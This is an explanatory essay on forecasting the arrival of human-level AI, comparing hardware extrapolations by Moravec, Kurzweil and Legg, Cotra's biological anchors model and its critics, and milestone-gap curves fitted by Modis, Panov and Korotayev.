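The same estimate of 10¹⁶ gives a date of 2011 or 2037, depending on the machine. The $1,000 condition looks arbitrary when hardware can be rented. Moravec chose it to represent a machine that costs less than a human worker, but renting part of a cluster by the hour can cost less than a worker long before the hardware sells for $1,000.

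### Moravec's dates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounted how his forecasts had changed over thirty years. In 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would fund such a project, so he changed his forecast to a supercomputer in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did.

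For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec raised the estimate to 10¹³. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In the late 1990s he raised it again, to 10¹⁴, but still expected the $1,000 machine by about 2030 because computing had become cheaper faster than he had assumed. The date stayed the same partly by luck, because two large revisions happened to cancel out.

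The 1988 supercomputer forecast came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. Robots did not become humanlike as a result, and robotics researchers had no access to such machines. Seegrid was then building vehicles that steered by sight using computers that performed about 10⁹ operations a second, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

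His $1,000 forecast has also come true, if a graphics card's 16-bit operations count. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022 at $1,599 (roughly $900 in 1998 money), can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ of them a second. An ordinary processor is still far below 100 million MIPS, but Moravec had likewise given Deep Blue credit for its specialised chips. Also in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could hold a conversation and write short programs but could not do most people's jobs.

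That is consistent with Moravec's view, because he expected human-level AI to come some time after the hardware. In his 1998 paper he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks. He thought the water would cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

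### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's 2001 essay estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010 and $1,000 computers around 2023. For the years after 2000, he assumed hardware specialised for neural networks, at least 100 times cheaper per calculation than an ordinary processor. He estimated that this made the date about six years earlier, so the date for ordinary $1,000 computers would have been closer to 2029.

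In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil halved the brain estimate to 10¹⁶ and kept the date of 2023. He used this formula for the calculations per second, S, that $1,000 buys in year y:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11

The curve describes double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. For 2023, the power of 3.4 is 4.505, so log₁₀ S = 16.03 and S is just over 10¹⁶. By then, the doubling time is only 11 months.

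Both hardware forecasts were too early. The first supercomputer on the TOP500 list to exceed 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s was China's Tianhe-2 in 2013, three years later than forecast. The $1,000 forecast missed by far more: based on Epoch AI's data, $1,000 of AI chips bought about 3.5 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second in early 2023, a three-hundredth of what the formula gives. Kurzweil had expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, keeping the growth rate rising. GPUs took over from faster processors instead, and they have not restored the one-year doubling time, let alone shortened it.

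Kurzweil's best-known dates are for AI itself. According to Erdil, he predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his description of an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do" by that year. He expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with AI, an event he calls the Singularity. The six years between the $1,000 computer and 2029 left time to develop the software. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and thought the most promising route to the software was to scan the brain in detail and copy its design.

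The 2029 forecast may still come true, but not in the way he described. The leading models of 2023 to 2026 do not copy the design of a scanned brain, and their developers trained them on machines that cost far more than $1,000. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about $7 billion worth of hardware. Rapid growth in spending has made up for price-performance that fell hundreds of times short of his curve.

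### Legg's dates

In his 2009 post, Legg extrapolated from fifty years of supercomputer speeds, measured with the test the TOP500 uses. He predicted about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The fastest machine of 2020, Fugaku, reached less than half of the first figure, and Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. Whether any machine has reached 10²⁰ depends on how speed is measured. Colossus had a theoretical peak of 2 × 10²⁰ at 16 bits in March 2025, five years early. On the 64-bit test that Legg used, reaching 10²⁰ by 2030 would require a machine 45 times faster than LineShine, which looks very unlikely because the top speed on the TOP500 has only doubled since 2022.

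Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to AGI and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. His date was therefore mainly a judgement about research. He thought 2025 was the single most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. His average was 2028, and he gave 90% probability to the period from 2018 to 2036. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, asked how Legg could be so confident when other experts, including the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed.

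Legg has barely changed his forecast since then. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. His most likely year has passed without general agreement that AGI exists, although most of his range is still consistent with events. In 2009 he correctly guessed that machine learning methods such as deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, would become powerful within ten years. He also guessed that neuroscientists who studied the cortex would be of little help for at least five.

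### Missing ideas or missing speed?

Moravec formed his view of hardware in opposition to his Stanford adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. As Moravec tells it, McCarthy argued in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI but that the field lacked the necessary theory. He joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, charts of computing power can't help forecasters predict when human-level AI will arrive.

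Moravec replied that AI had made little progress because its researchers had been stuck with slow machines. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because laboratories bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones. In the 1960s they used machines that cost a few million dollars. By the early 1980s they used a Digital VAX that cost $100,000, and a few years later a Sun workstation that cost $10,000, both roughly as fast as the 1960s machines. After 1990 prices could fall no further, and the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

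Moravec then matched abilities to computing speeds. A program with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS could track a patch of grey in a complicated image, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. He compared this with computer chess, which had access to the fastest machines throughout the freeze because of its prestige. Chess programs went from playing very badly to beating the world champion in forty years, which he credited to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions a program could examine.

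This evidence fits Moravec's view but doesn't rule out McCarthy's. Programs improved while computers got faster, so the match between speed and ability cannot show how much each change contributed. Chess may also be unusually well suited to brute calculation.

Events since then count heavily against McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. Erdil notes that the computation used to train leading models passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2023. A machine performing a million operations a second would need about 30 billion years to do that much. The ideas that transformed AI in practice were mostly ways of using more computation, though someone may yet find a theory that makes such training unnecessary. The timing also supports Moravec. When Legg wrote in 2009, researchers had just found that graphics cards could speed up the training of large deep belief networks about a hundredfold,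 and deep learning took over the field in the following years.

McCarthy was right that speed was not enough. AI researchers have had far more than 10¹⁴ operations a second for years, and AI still falls short of people at some tasks. Erdil reproduces a table from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that lists what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering. Developers needed new methods as well as larger machines to get from the AI of 2016 to the systems of 2025.

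Moravec also wrongly expected that nobody would devote an expensive supercomputer to humanlike intelligence. Companies now build the world's largest machines for AI, for a reason he had already described in 1998. A factory could train a program on a supercomputer, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in a robot, and then copy the result into millions of robots. Even a very expensive machine can pay for itself when its cost is spread over that many copies. But his factor of 1,000 was far too low, since Colossus was about two million times as fast as his estimate for the brain.

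Erdil has estimated the chance of finding the missing ideas by 2030. In his model, finding an algorithm as good as the brain's takes a certain amount of computation. By his estimate, the world had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP on AI by early 2025, and evolution can have used at most about 10⁴⁵. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of those 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is higher, since extra computation can make up for a worse algorithm. He spread the probability evenly because nobody knows how hard the search is, so the 20% mostly reflects that ignorance.

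## Estimating the compute needed to train a brain-like system

Moravec and Kurzweil projected when computers would be able to run a brain-like system. Ajeya Cotra (2020), then at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train one, which takes far more computation. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, her report on transformative AI (TAI), built on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation.

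### Running and training

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that a training program adjusts. Running the network once takes a roughly fixed amount of computation per parameter. Training runs the network on an enormous number of examples, so the total computation is the computation for one run multiplied by the number of examples the network needs.

Machine learning systems need far more experience than people do. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years of play. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which a person would take about 3,000 years to read.

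Larger networks also need more data than smaller ones. Cotra wrote the total as

Training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the computation the system does per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much information as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and the system needs K × Pᵅ data points. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds each data point takes. Cotra estimated from existing networks that α is about 0.8 and K is about 1,700. A network with ten times as many parameters then needs about six times as many data points. It also does about ten times as much computation per subjective second, so training it takes about 60 times as much computation.

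Cotra tried the formula on a system that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed each data point would take an hour of play, or 3,600 seconds. She also assumed the system would have 3 × 10⁹ parameters and use 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which puts its size between a bee's brain and a mouse's. It would need about 6 × 10¹⁰ data points, so training would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million at 2020 prices. She thought this explained why nobody had built such a system.

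Cotra set F for a transformative model at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central figure for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolved ones. She then used the fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to estimate that the model would have 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

### Effective horizon length

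The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to show whether a change to a system improved it. This takes almost no time for a program that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

Her case for long horizons starts from the premise that, to transform the economy by itself, a model would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as people do. Standard training methods are much less efficient, so developers might have to train a system to be a good learner. Animals evolved this ability over generations that lasted months or years, and two systems may need a similar length of experience before developers can tell which learns better.

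However, developers might avoid such long waits. A human expert can often judge a step before its consequences are known, and a system can imitate experts or build a long argument out of short steps. OpenAI's Dota 2 program trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game takes 20 minutes. Its fast tactics made up for its mediocre strategy.

A real task needs skills of many durations, and Cotra showed how strongly the compute needed for training depends on the mix. Suppose that a fraction q of the training data can have a horizon of one second, the same fraction of the remainder a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 20%, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

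Progress since 2020 favours the shorter horizons. Developers still do much of their training by having models predict the next token, and the resulting systems can complete tasks that take people hours. Developers have also added training that gives feedback only at the end of a longer task, so the effective horizon is now longer than one token, but nobody has needed horizons of years to build these systems.

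The effective horizon differs from METR's time horizon. A model trained with a short effective horizon can have a long time horizon if what it learned carries over to longer tasks.

### The six anchors

Cotra used biology to make six estimates, called biological anchors, of the training compute a developer would need with 2020 algorithms. Each estimate is a wide probability distribution, and the table shows the medians.

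| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
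| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would be enough to run one copy of the finished model for nearly 100 billion years.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and got 10²⁴ FLOP. She raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems already needed much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Then she cut off the low end of the distribution, which moved the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. AlphaStar had used 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million, and she reasoned that if a little more had been enough for transformative AI, some company would already have paid for it.

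The evolution anchor treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s. With 10²¹ of these animals alive at any time, their nervous systems together performed 10²⁵ FLOP each second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Cotra believed engineers could need less computation than evolution did, for instance by using smaller populations, but she didn't lower the estimate because she might also have undercounted evolution's computation.

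The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so a system with that many parameters might be enough. Cotra doubted this because she calculated that, if it were true, researchers could have trained the video game learner for about $2 million, and they had not managed to build one.

She put a 90% probability on the evolution anchor's amount of compute, or less, being enough. She pointed out that AlphaStar's training run used less computation than animals perform in one second, yet it learned far more than would be expected from one second of evolution. For the remaining 10%, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

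### From FLOP to dates

Cotra turned these amounts into dates by projecting the price of computation, the largest budget for a training run, and the efficiency of algorithms. More efficient algorithms let developers get the same result with fewer FLOP. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, so it can be compared with a threshold stated in FLOP for that year's algorithms.

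According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, until both trends eventually level off. She also assumes that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a share similar to what past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project took.

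The medium-horizon anchor shows how these assumptions combine. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so at her rate of price decline, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about 75 million times less than the anchor requires. If spending and algorithmic efficiency both double every two years and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, effective compute grows 2.6 times a year. Spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s, after which effective compute grows by less than a factor of two a year. This simplified calculation gives a date in the mid-2040s, but the date is later if it accounts for hardware and algorithmic progress levelling off.

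Combining all the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model gave too much probability to early dates because it left out obstacles such as regulation.

### Faster growth than expected

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model again in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He used a comparison that John Crox had published in 2025 with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, and it grew about 10.7 times. (The rate of 2.6 above applies only after 2025, because Cotra expected a rapid rise in spending before then.)

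Faster algorithmic progress than Cotra expected accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled annually. She was close on spending and hardware prices, though she had not allowed for companies making their training runs longer.

Suppose, for example, that the threshold is 10.5 orders of magnitude above the effective compute of 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years, and it reaches the threshold after 19 years, in 2039. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, each order of magnitude takes just under a year, and it reaches the threshold in 2030.

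Alexander understated the importance of the choice of anchor when he concluded that it mattered little next to the growth rate. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes nearly 13 years to cover at the slower growth rate and seven at the faster one. But he is right that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, since keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes Cotra's dates.

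Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who took six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it was as accurate as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the amount required had halved about every 16 months.

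She then assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a simple image benchmark, whereas no benchmark existed for a transformative task, and such a task might require progress on several problems. The study's own rate, a halving every 16 months, is a gain of 1.7 times a year and would also have been too low. Her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in this term, and the difference between the study's rate and the later one accounts for the rest.

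### How fast do algorithms improve?

According to Alexander, later research found that the measured rate of progress varies by an order of magnitude depending on the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found many of the available efficiency gains. They had more room to improve on tasks that leading language models were only beginning to manage.

Chess programs show that the rate also depends on scale. Michael Hippke's experiments compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation, but no realistic amount of extra computation would bring Fritz up to the standard of 2015. The same improvement saves a factor of 50 in computation at the 1995 level of play and far more at the 2015 level. A forecaster who applies a single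 efficiency factor assumes that a gain measured at one scale holds at another.

Small refinements explain little of the progress in language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) on five such refinements, including a different way of encoding word order and a better way of splitting text into tokens. Together, the five improved training efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. The researchers covered methods only up to mid-2023, and other tricks might add another factor of two.

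Some larger changes don't fit neatly into an efficiency factor, because they make new things practical rather than only reducing the compute needed for what developers could already do. The original transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could in principle handle a text of any length, but with anything beyond a fairly short text, its demand for memory left the processors almost idle. Later designs removed much of this limit and made long inputs practical.

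Progress also depends on how much work people put into it. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At a constant price, tripling the efficiency would take about 110 steps and cost around $275,000. The price would probably rise as easy ideas ran out, and an improvement to a small model may not help a large one. Still, a forecaster who extends a yearly rate of progress assumes that companies will keep increasing their research effort enough to sustain it.

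Since 2024, leading models have also used much more computation while answering a question. Developers can now achieve an ability partly through computation in training and partly through computation in use, so training compute has become a less complete measure of the total compute the ability requires.

### Revisions and Davidson's model

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040. She put its probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, according to *Forecasting*. In her original model, the probability before 2030 was about 8%.

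Her colleague Tom Davidson replaced the fixed growth rates with a simulated economy in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). In his model, companies decide how much to invest in hardware research, software research and training runs, which determines how quickly effective compute grows. AI that automates part of the research speeds up further progress. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson counts every algorithmic improvement as an increase in effective compute and assumes that developers reach AGI by scaling up and improving current methods.

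Alexander gives 2053 as the median for Cotra's model, and Davidson's changes moved it to 2043. Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth figures and got 2030. Alexander does not think automated research explains why the original forecasts were too late, because its effects had barely begun.

The new growth figures don't measure how much computation AGI needs, and Davidson's dates, like Cotra's, depend heavily on that amount. Even without Crox's update, one aggressive setting of Davidson's model, with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, gave a median date of late 2033 for the automation of all work.

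Sarma and colleagues report that models of this type now tend to give dates in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test the models' assumptions and compare the predictions with events, as climate scientists and economists do with their own models.

### Can biology set the threshold?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the computation a task requires depends on the algorithm, and that nature's algorithms have little in common with those of engineers. Alexander's 2022 review applied the point to the evolution anchor: worms eating other worms and scientists in a laboratory are such different ways of designing a mind that the compute used by one is no guide to the compute needed by the other.

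The objection also applies to the other anchors, though less strongly. The evolution anchor compares two entirely different searches. The neural network anchors take only the brain's processing speed from biology, and Cotra estimated the amount of training from how much data actual networks need. But her method still assumes that a network about as large as the brain, trained with methods like those of 2020, could do what a brain does.

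Yudkowsky imagined Open Philanthropy answering that the model already allows for better algorithms. His reply, which Alexander quotes, was a challenge to play Go at a professional level with the technology of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016. That factor is three or four doublings, about what Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress would give for a decade. In 2006, however, researchers were only starting to work out how to train deep networks, and so modest an increase in computing power could not have made up for the missing methods.

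Yudkowsky's example shows that an efficiency rate can describe improvements to a working method without capturing the invention of a new one. If developers need a new method, Cotra's model cannot predict when they will invent it. A new method could also make her thresholds far too high.

Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. He agreed that developers would probably not create transformative AI by one huge round of trial and error. He valued the model because it estimated when even such a wasteful approach would become affordable. If developers find a more efficient method, transformative AI would come earlier, so the model gives a soft upper limit on the date.

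On this reading, Yudkowsky's prediction of better methods is compatible with the upper limit but counts against treating 2050 as the median, because a date by which even a wasteful approach should work is later than the date one should expect. Karnofsky used the model to argue against early dates as well as late ones. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060, and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%. An upper limit cannot support that last judgement, because it does not count against early dates.

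In his 2026 review, Alexander sided partly with each of them. He saw no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had predicted, and effective compute had remained a useful measure of progress. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better, and Alexander thought deep learning had succeeded quickly. Some of Yudkowsky's supporters count the reasoning models of 2024, which improve their answers by using more computation, as the kind of new paradigm he meant. Alexander considers them too small a change to qualify.

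Alexander's favourable verdict relies on agreement with other forecasts, which is a weakness. He pointed out that correcting the growth rates gives a date of about 2030, in line with what many forecasters now expect. AGI had not arrived when he wrote, so this agreement cannot show that Cotra had the right threshold. He acknowledged that her weighted average of anchors might have landed near a sensible value by luck.

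Critics of the model object most strongly to its training requirement, which they regard as the difficult part of the forecast, and they consider Cotra's figure for it a guess. Kokotajlo has recalled that he put his own values into her spreadsheet around the time it came out and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can yield 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition determines the result. Kokotajlo answered that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions, and that its purpose was partly to make them explicit. Both can be right, because the spreadsheet helps people find out where they disagree but provides no evidence about which threshold is correct.

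*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) makes the related criticism that Cotra's combined distribution, which covers more than 20 orders of magnitude of computation, is so wide that the biological arguments may hardly reduce a reader's uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought the model was still too confident, because Cotra had used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. If she had used ranges instead, the model would have assigned more probability to very early dates.

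In his review of an early draft, later shared as *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman questioned how Cotra had combined the anchors. She used a weighted mixture, which is appropriate when the estimates are rival theories. Noisy measurements of one quantity are usually averaged instead, with more weight given to the more precise ones. Mixing two equally uncertain estimates of 10³¹ and 10³⁷ produces a distribution spread around both values, while averaging their logarithms produces a single, narrower peak at 10³⁴. Cotra's anchors look more like rivals, since one lifetime and the whole of evolution cannot both be the right amount of training.

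The lower anchors are becoming testable. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year since then, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, and AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. At the same growth rate, effective compute would reach the short-horizon median in about 2028 and the medium-horizon median in about 2031. If it does and AI still falls short, the case for the higher thresholds will be stronger.

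## Measuring the gaps between past breakthroughs

A forecaster who extrapolates from past breakthroughs needs no estimate of the brain's processing power or of training compute. The record is a list of milestones, the events the forecaster counts as major breakthroughs, and the method uses only their dates:

1. Choose the milestones.
2. Give each one a date.
3. Measure the gap between each milestone and the next.
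4. Fit a curve to the gaps.
5. Extend the curve to the next milestone, or to the point where the gaps shrink to nothing.

People have done this for more than a century. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams worked out when the acceleration of history would reach its limit. He got 1921 from one calculation and 2025 from another, according to Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*.

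### Three lists

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the list that most later work uses. His first attempt had 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so he collected 13 lists for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar of the universe's history, compressed into one year, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, and 25 events chosen by the Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis supplied the dates for Boyer's events, and the thirteenth list was his own.

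This gave him 302 dates. He sorted them into time intervals, with longer ones for the more distant past, and chose each interval to capture one cluster of dates. He then turned each cluster into a single milestone, which gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, both dated 1995.

Kurzweil reproduced this list, minus the Big Bang, in *The Singularity Is Near*. He plotted each milestone's age against the time to the next one, and the points fell along a fairly straight line. He also drew a similar chart called "Countdown to Singularity", but Korotayev could not find out where its data came from. Kurzweil fitted no formula to either chart, so he did not calculate his 2045 date for the Singularity this way.

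The Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a third list in Moscow in 2003, without knowing of Modis's work. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", beginning with the origin of life and ending with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Panov worked mostly from Russian books and articles and Modis used only works in English, so they had no source in common. Their choices differ a good deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

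### Korotayev's curve

Korotayev turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 50 years becomes 0.02 milestones per year. The hyperbola he fitted to Kurzweil's version of Modis's list has the unrounded form

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The constant 2.054 determines how fast the gaps shrink. Suppose that x years remain until the singularity, and that the next milestone arrives when a fraction r of that time is left. The gap is then (1 − r)x years, and the rate is 1 divided by the gap:

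rate = [1/(1 − r)] / x

So 1/(1 − r) = 2.054, which makes r about 0.51. Each gap is about half as long as the one before and takes up slightly less than half of the remaining time. For example, a milestone 1,000 years before the end is followed by gaps of 487, 250 and 128 years.

Taken literally and started from the 1995 milestone, the formula puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027, with infinitely many more before 2029. Korotayev doesn't expect this, because he thinks the acceleration began to fade some decades ago, as world population growth did after following a similar curve.

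He got almost the same result from Panov's list, with a constant of 1.886 and a singularity in 2027. Panov had fitted the same list by assuming that each period was shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67. In his fit, the periods shrank to nothing in 2004, 23 years earlier.

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, also extended the pattern backwards and concluded that the chemical evolution that led to the first life took 5 to 7 billion years. The Earth was about half a billion years old when life appeared, so he proposed that the process had begun elsewhere in the galaxy. A simpler explanation is that the pattern does not hold outside the period he fitted.

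### Modis's two curves

Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all his milestones were equally important, which makes the complexity each one adds proportional to 1 divided by the gap that follows it. He was therefore measuring the same thing as Korotayev, but he plotted it against the milestone's number, from 1 to 27, instead of its year. The 28th had no value yet because the next milestone had not happened.

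His first curve was an exponential, in which each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap is 0.47 times as long as the last. In calendar time this is a hyperbola like Korotayev's, whose gaps also shrink by a constant factor. Counting from 1995, the next gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years put milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and the series ends in about 2020. Korotayev used nearly the same list and got an end date nine years later.

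Modis's second curve was the slope of a logistic curve, which rises, peaks and falls symmetrically:

Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

Here x is the number of the milestone, x₀ the position of the peak, α the steepness, and M the total complexity that all milestones will ever add. The best fit put the peak at milestone 27.89, or about 1990. After that the gaps grow again, to 38, 45 and 69 years. Modis counted them from 2000 in the text of the 2002 paper, which put the next milestone in 2038, but in later papers he counted from 1995 and got 2033.

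The data did not strongly favour either curve. In Modis's test of fit, the chance of seeing deviations at least as large as the actual ones was 70% if the logistic is correct and 30% if the exponential is, so neither curve can be rejected. The two differ most clearly over the gap from 1950 to 1995, which lasted 45 years. The logistic implies about 42 years and the exponential about 29.

In an update with the same title, Modis (2020) reported that the milestones predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not occurred, and took this as confirmation that no singularity was approaching. He has since added AI to his list, dated 2023. By that count, the gap after 1995 lasted 28 years, about 15 years longer than the exponential predicted and ten years shorter than the logistic predicted.

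The logistic therefore came closer, but Modis was judging his own forecast. The test also depends on which events count as milestones, and there is no rule for deciding that. Someone who counts the smartphone (2007) and CRISPR gene editing (2012) could argue that the exponential was roughly right until then.

### An example with 14 dates

Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses a shorter list of milestones that covers only human history. He compiled it for *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from 128 events. These came from Sagan, Boyer, a list he made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, 25 ChatGPT suggestions that he checked and edited, and a few additions by other scientists. He dates each milestone to when society began to feel its effects.

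| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Earliest burials | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Earliest rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 |
| Agriculture, first cities | 10,070 | 4,620 |
| Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 |
| Buddha, democracy, city states | 2,536 | 1,121 |
| Zero and decimals | 1,415 | 928 |
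| Renaissance, printing press | 487 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 97 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | −23 (2023) | ? |

The following calculation is an illustration of the method and not a forecast. The gaps shrink from 400,000 years to 28 in twelve steps. The last is 0.00007 times the first, and the twelfth root of 0.00007 is about 0.45, so on average each gap is 0.45 times as long as the one before. If this continues, the next gap is 12.6 years, which puts the next milestone in about 2036. All the remaining gaps together last

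28 × 0.45 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 23 years

and the series ends in about 2046.

Without the AI entry, the last gap is 46 years and the average ratio is 0.44. The remaining gaps then add up to 36 years, counted from 1995, so the series ends in about 2031. Projecting from this shorter list puts the next milestone in 2015. AI came eight years later, and a longer last gap lengthens every gap projected after it, so adding this one milestone moves the end date 15 years later.

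Other small changes have effects of very different sizes:

| Change to the list | End of the series |
|---|---|
| None | 2046 |
| Leave out AI | 2031 |
| Leave out the internet | 2085 |
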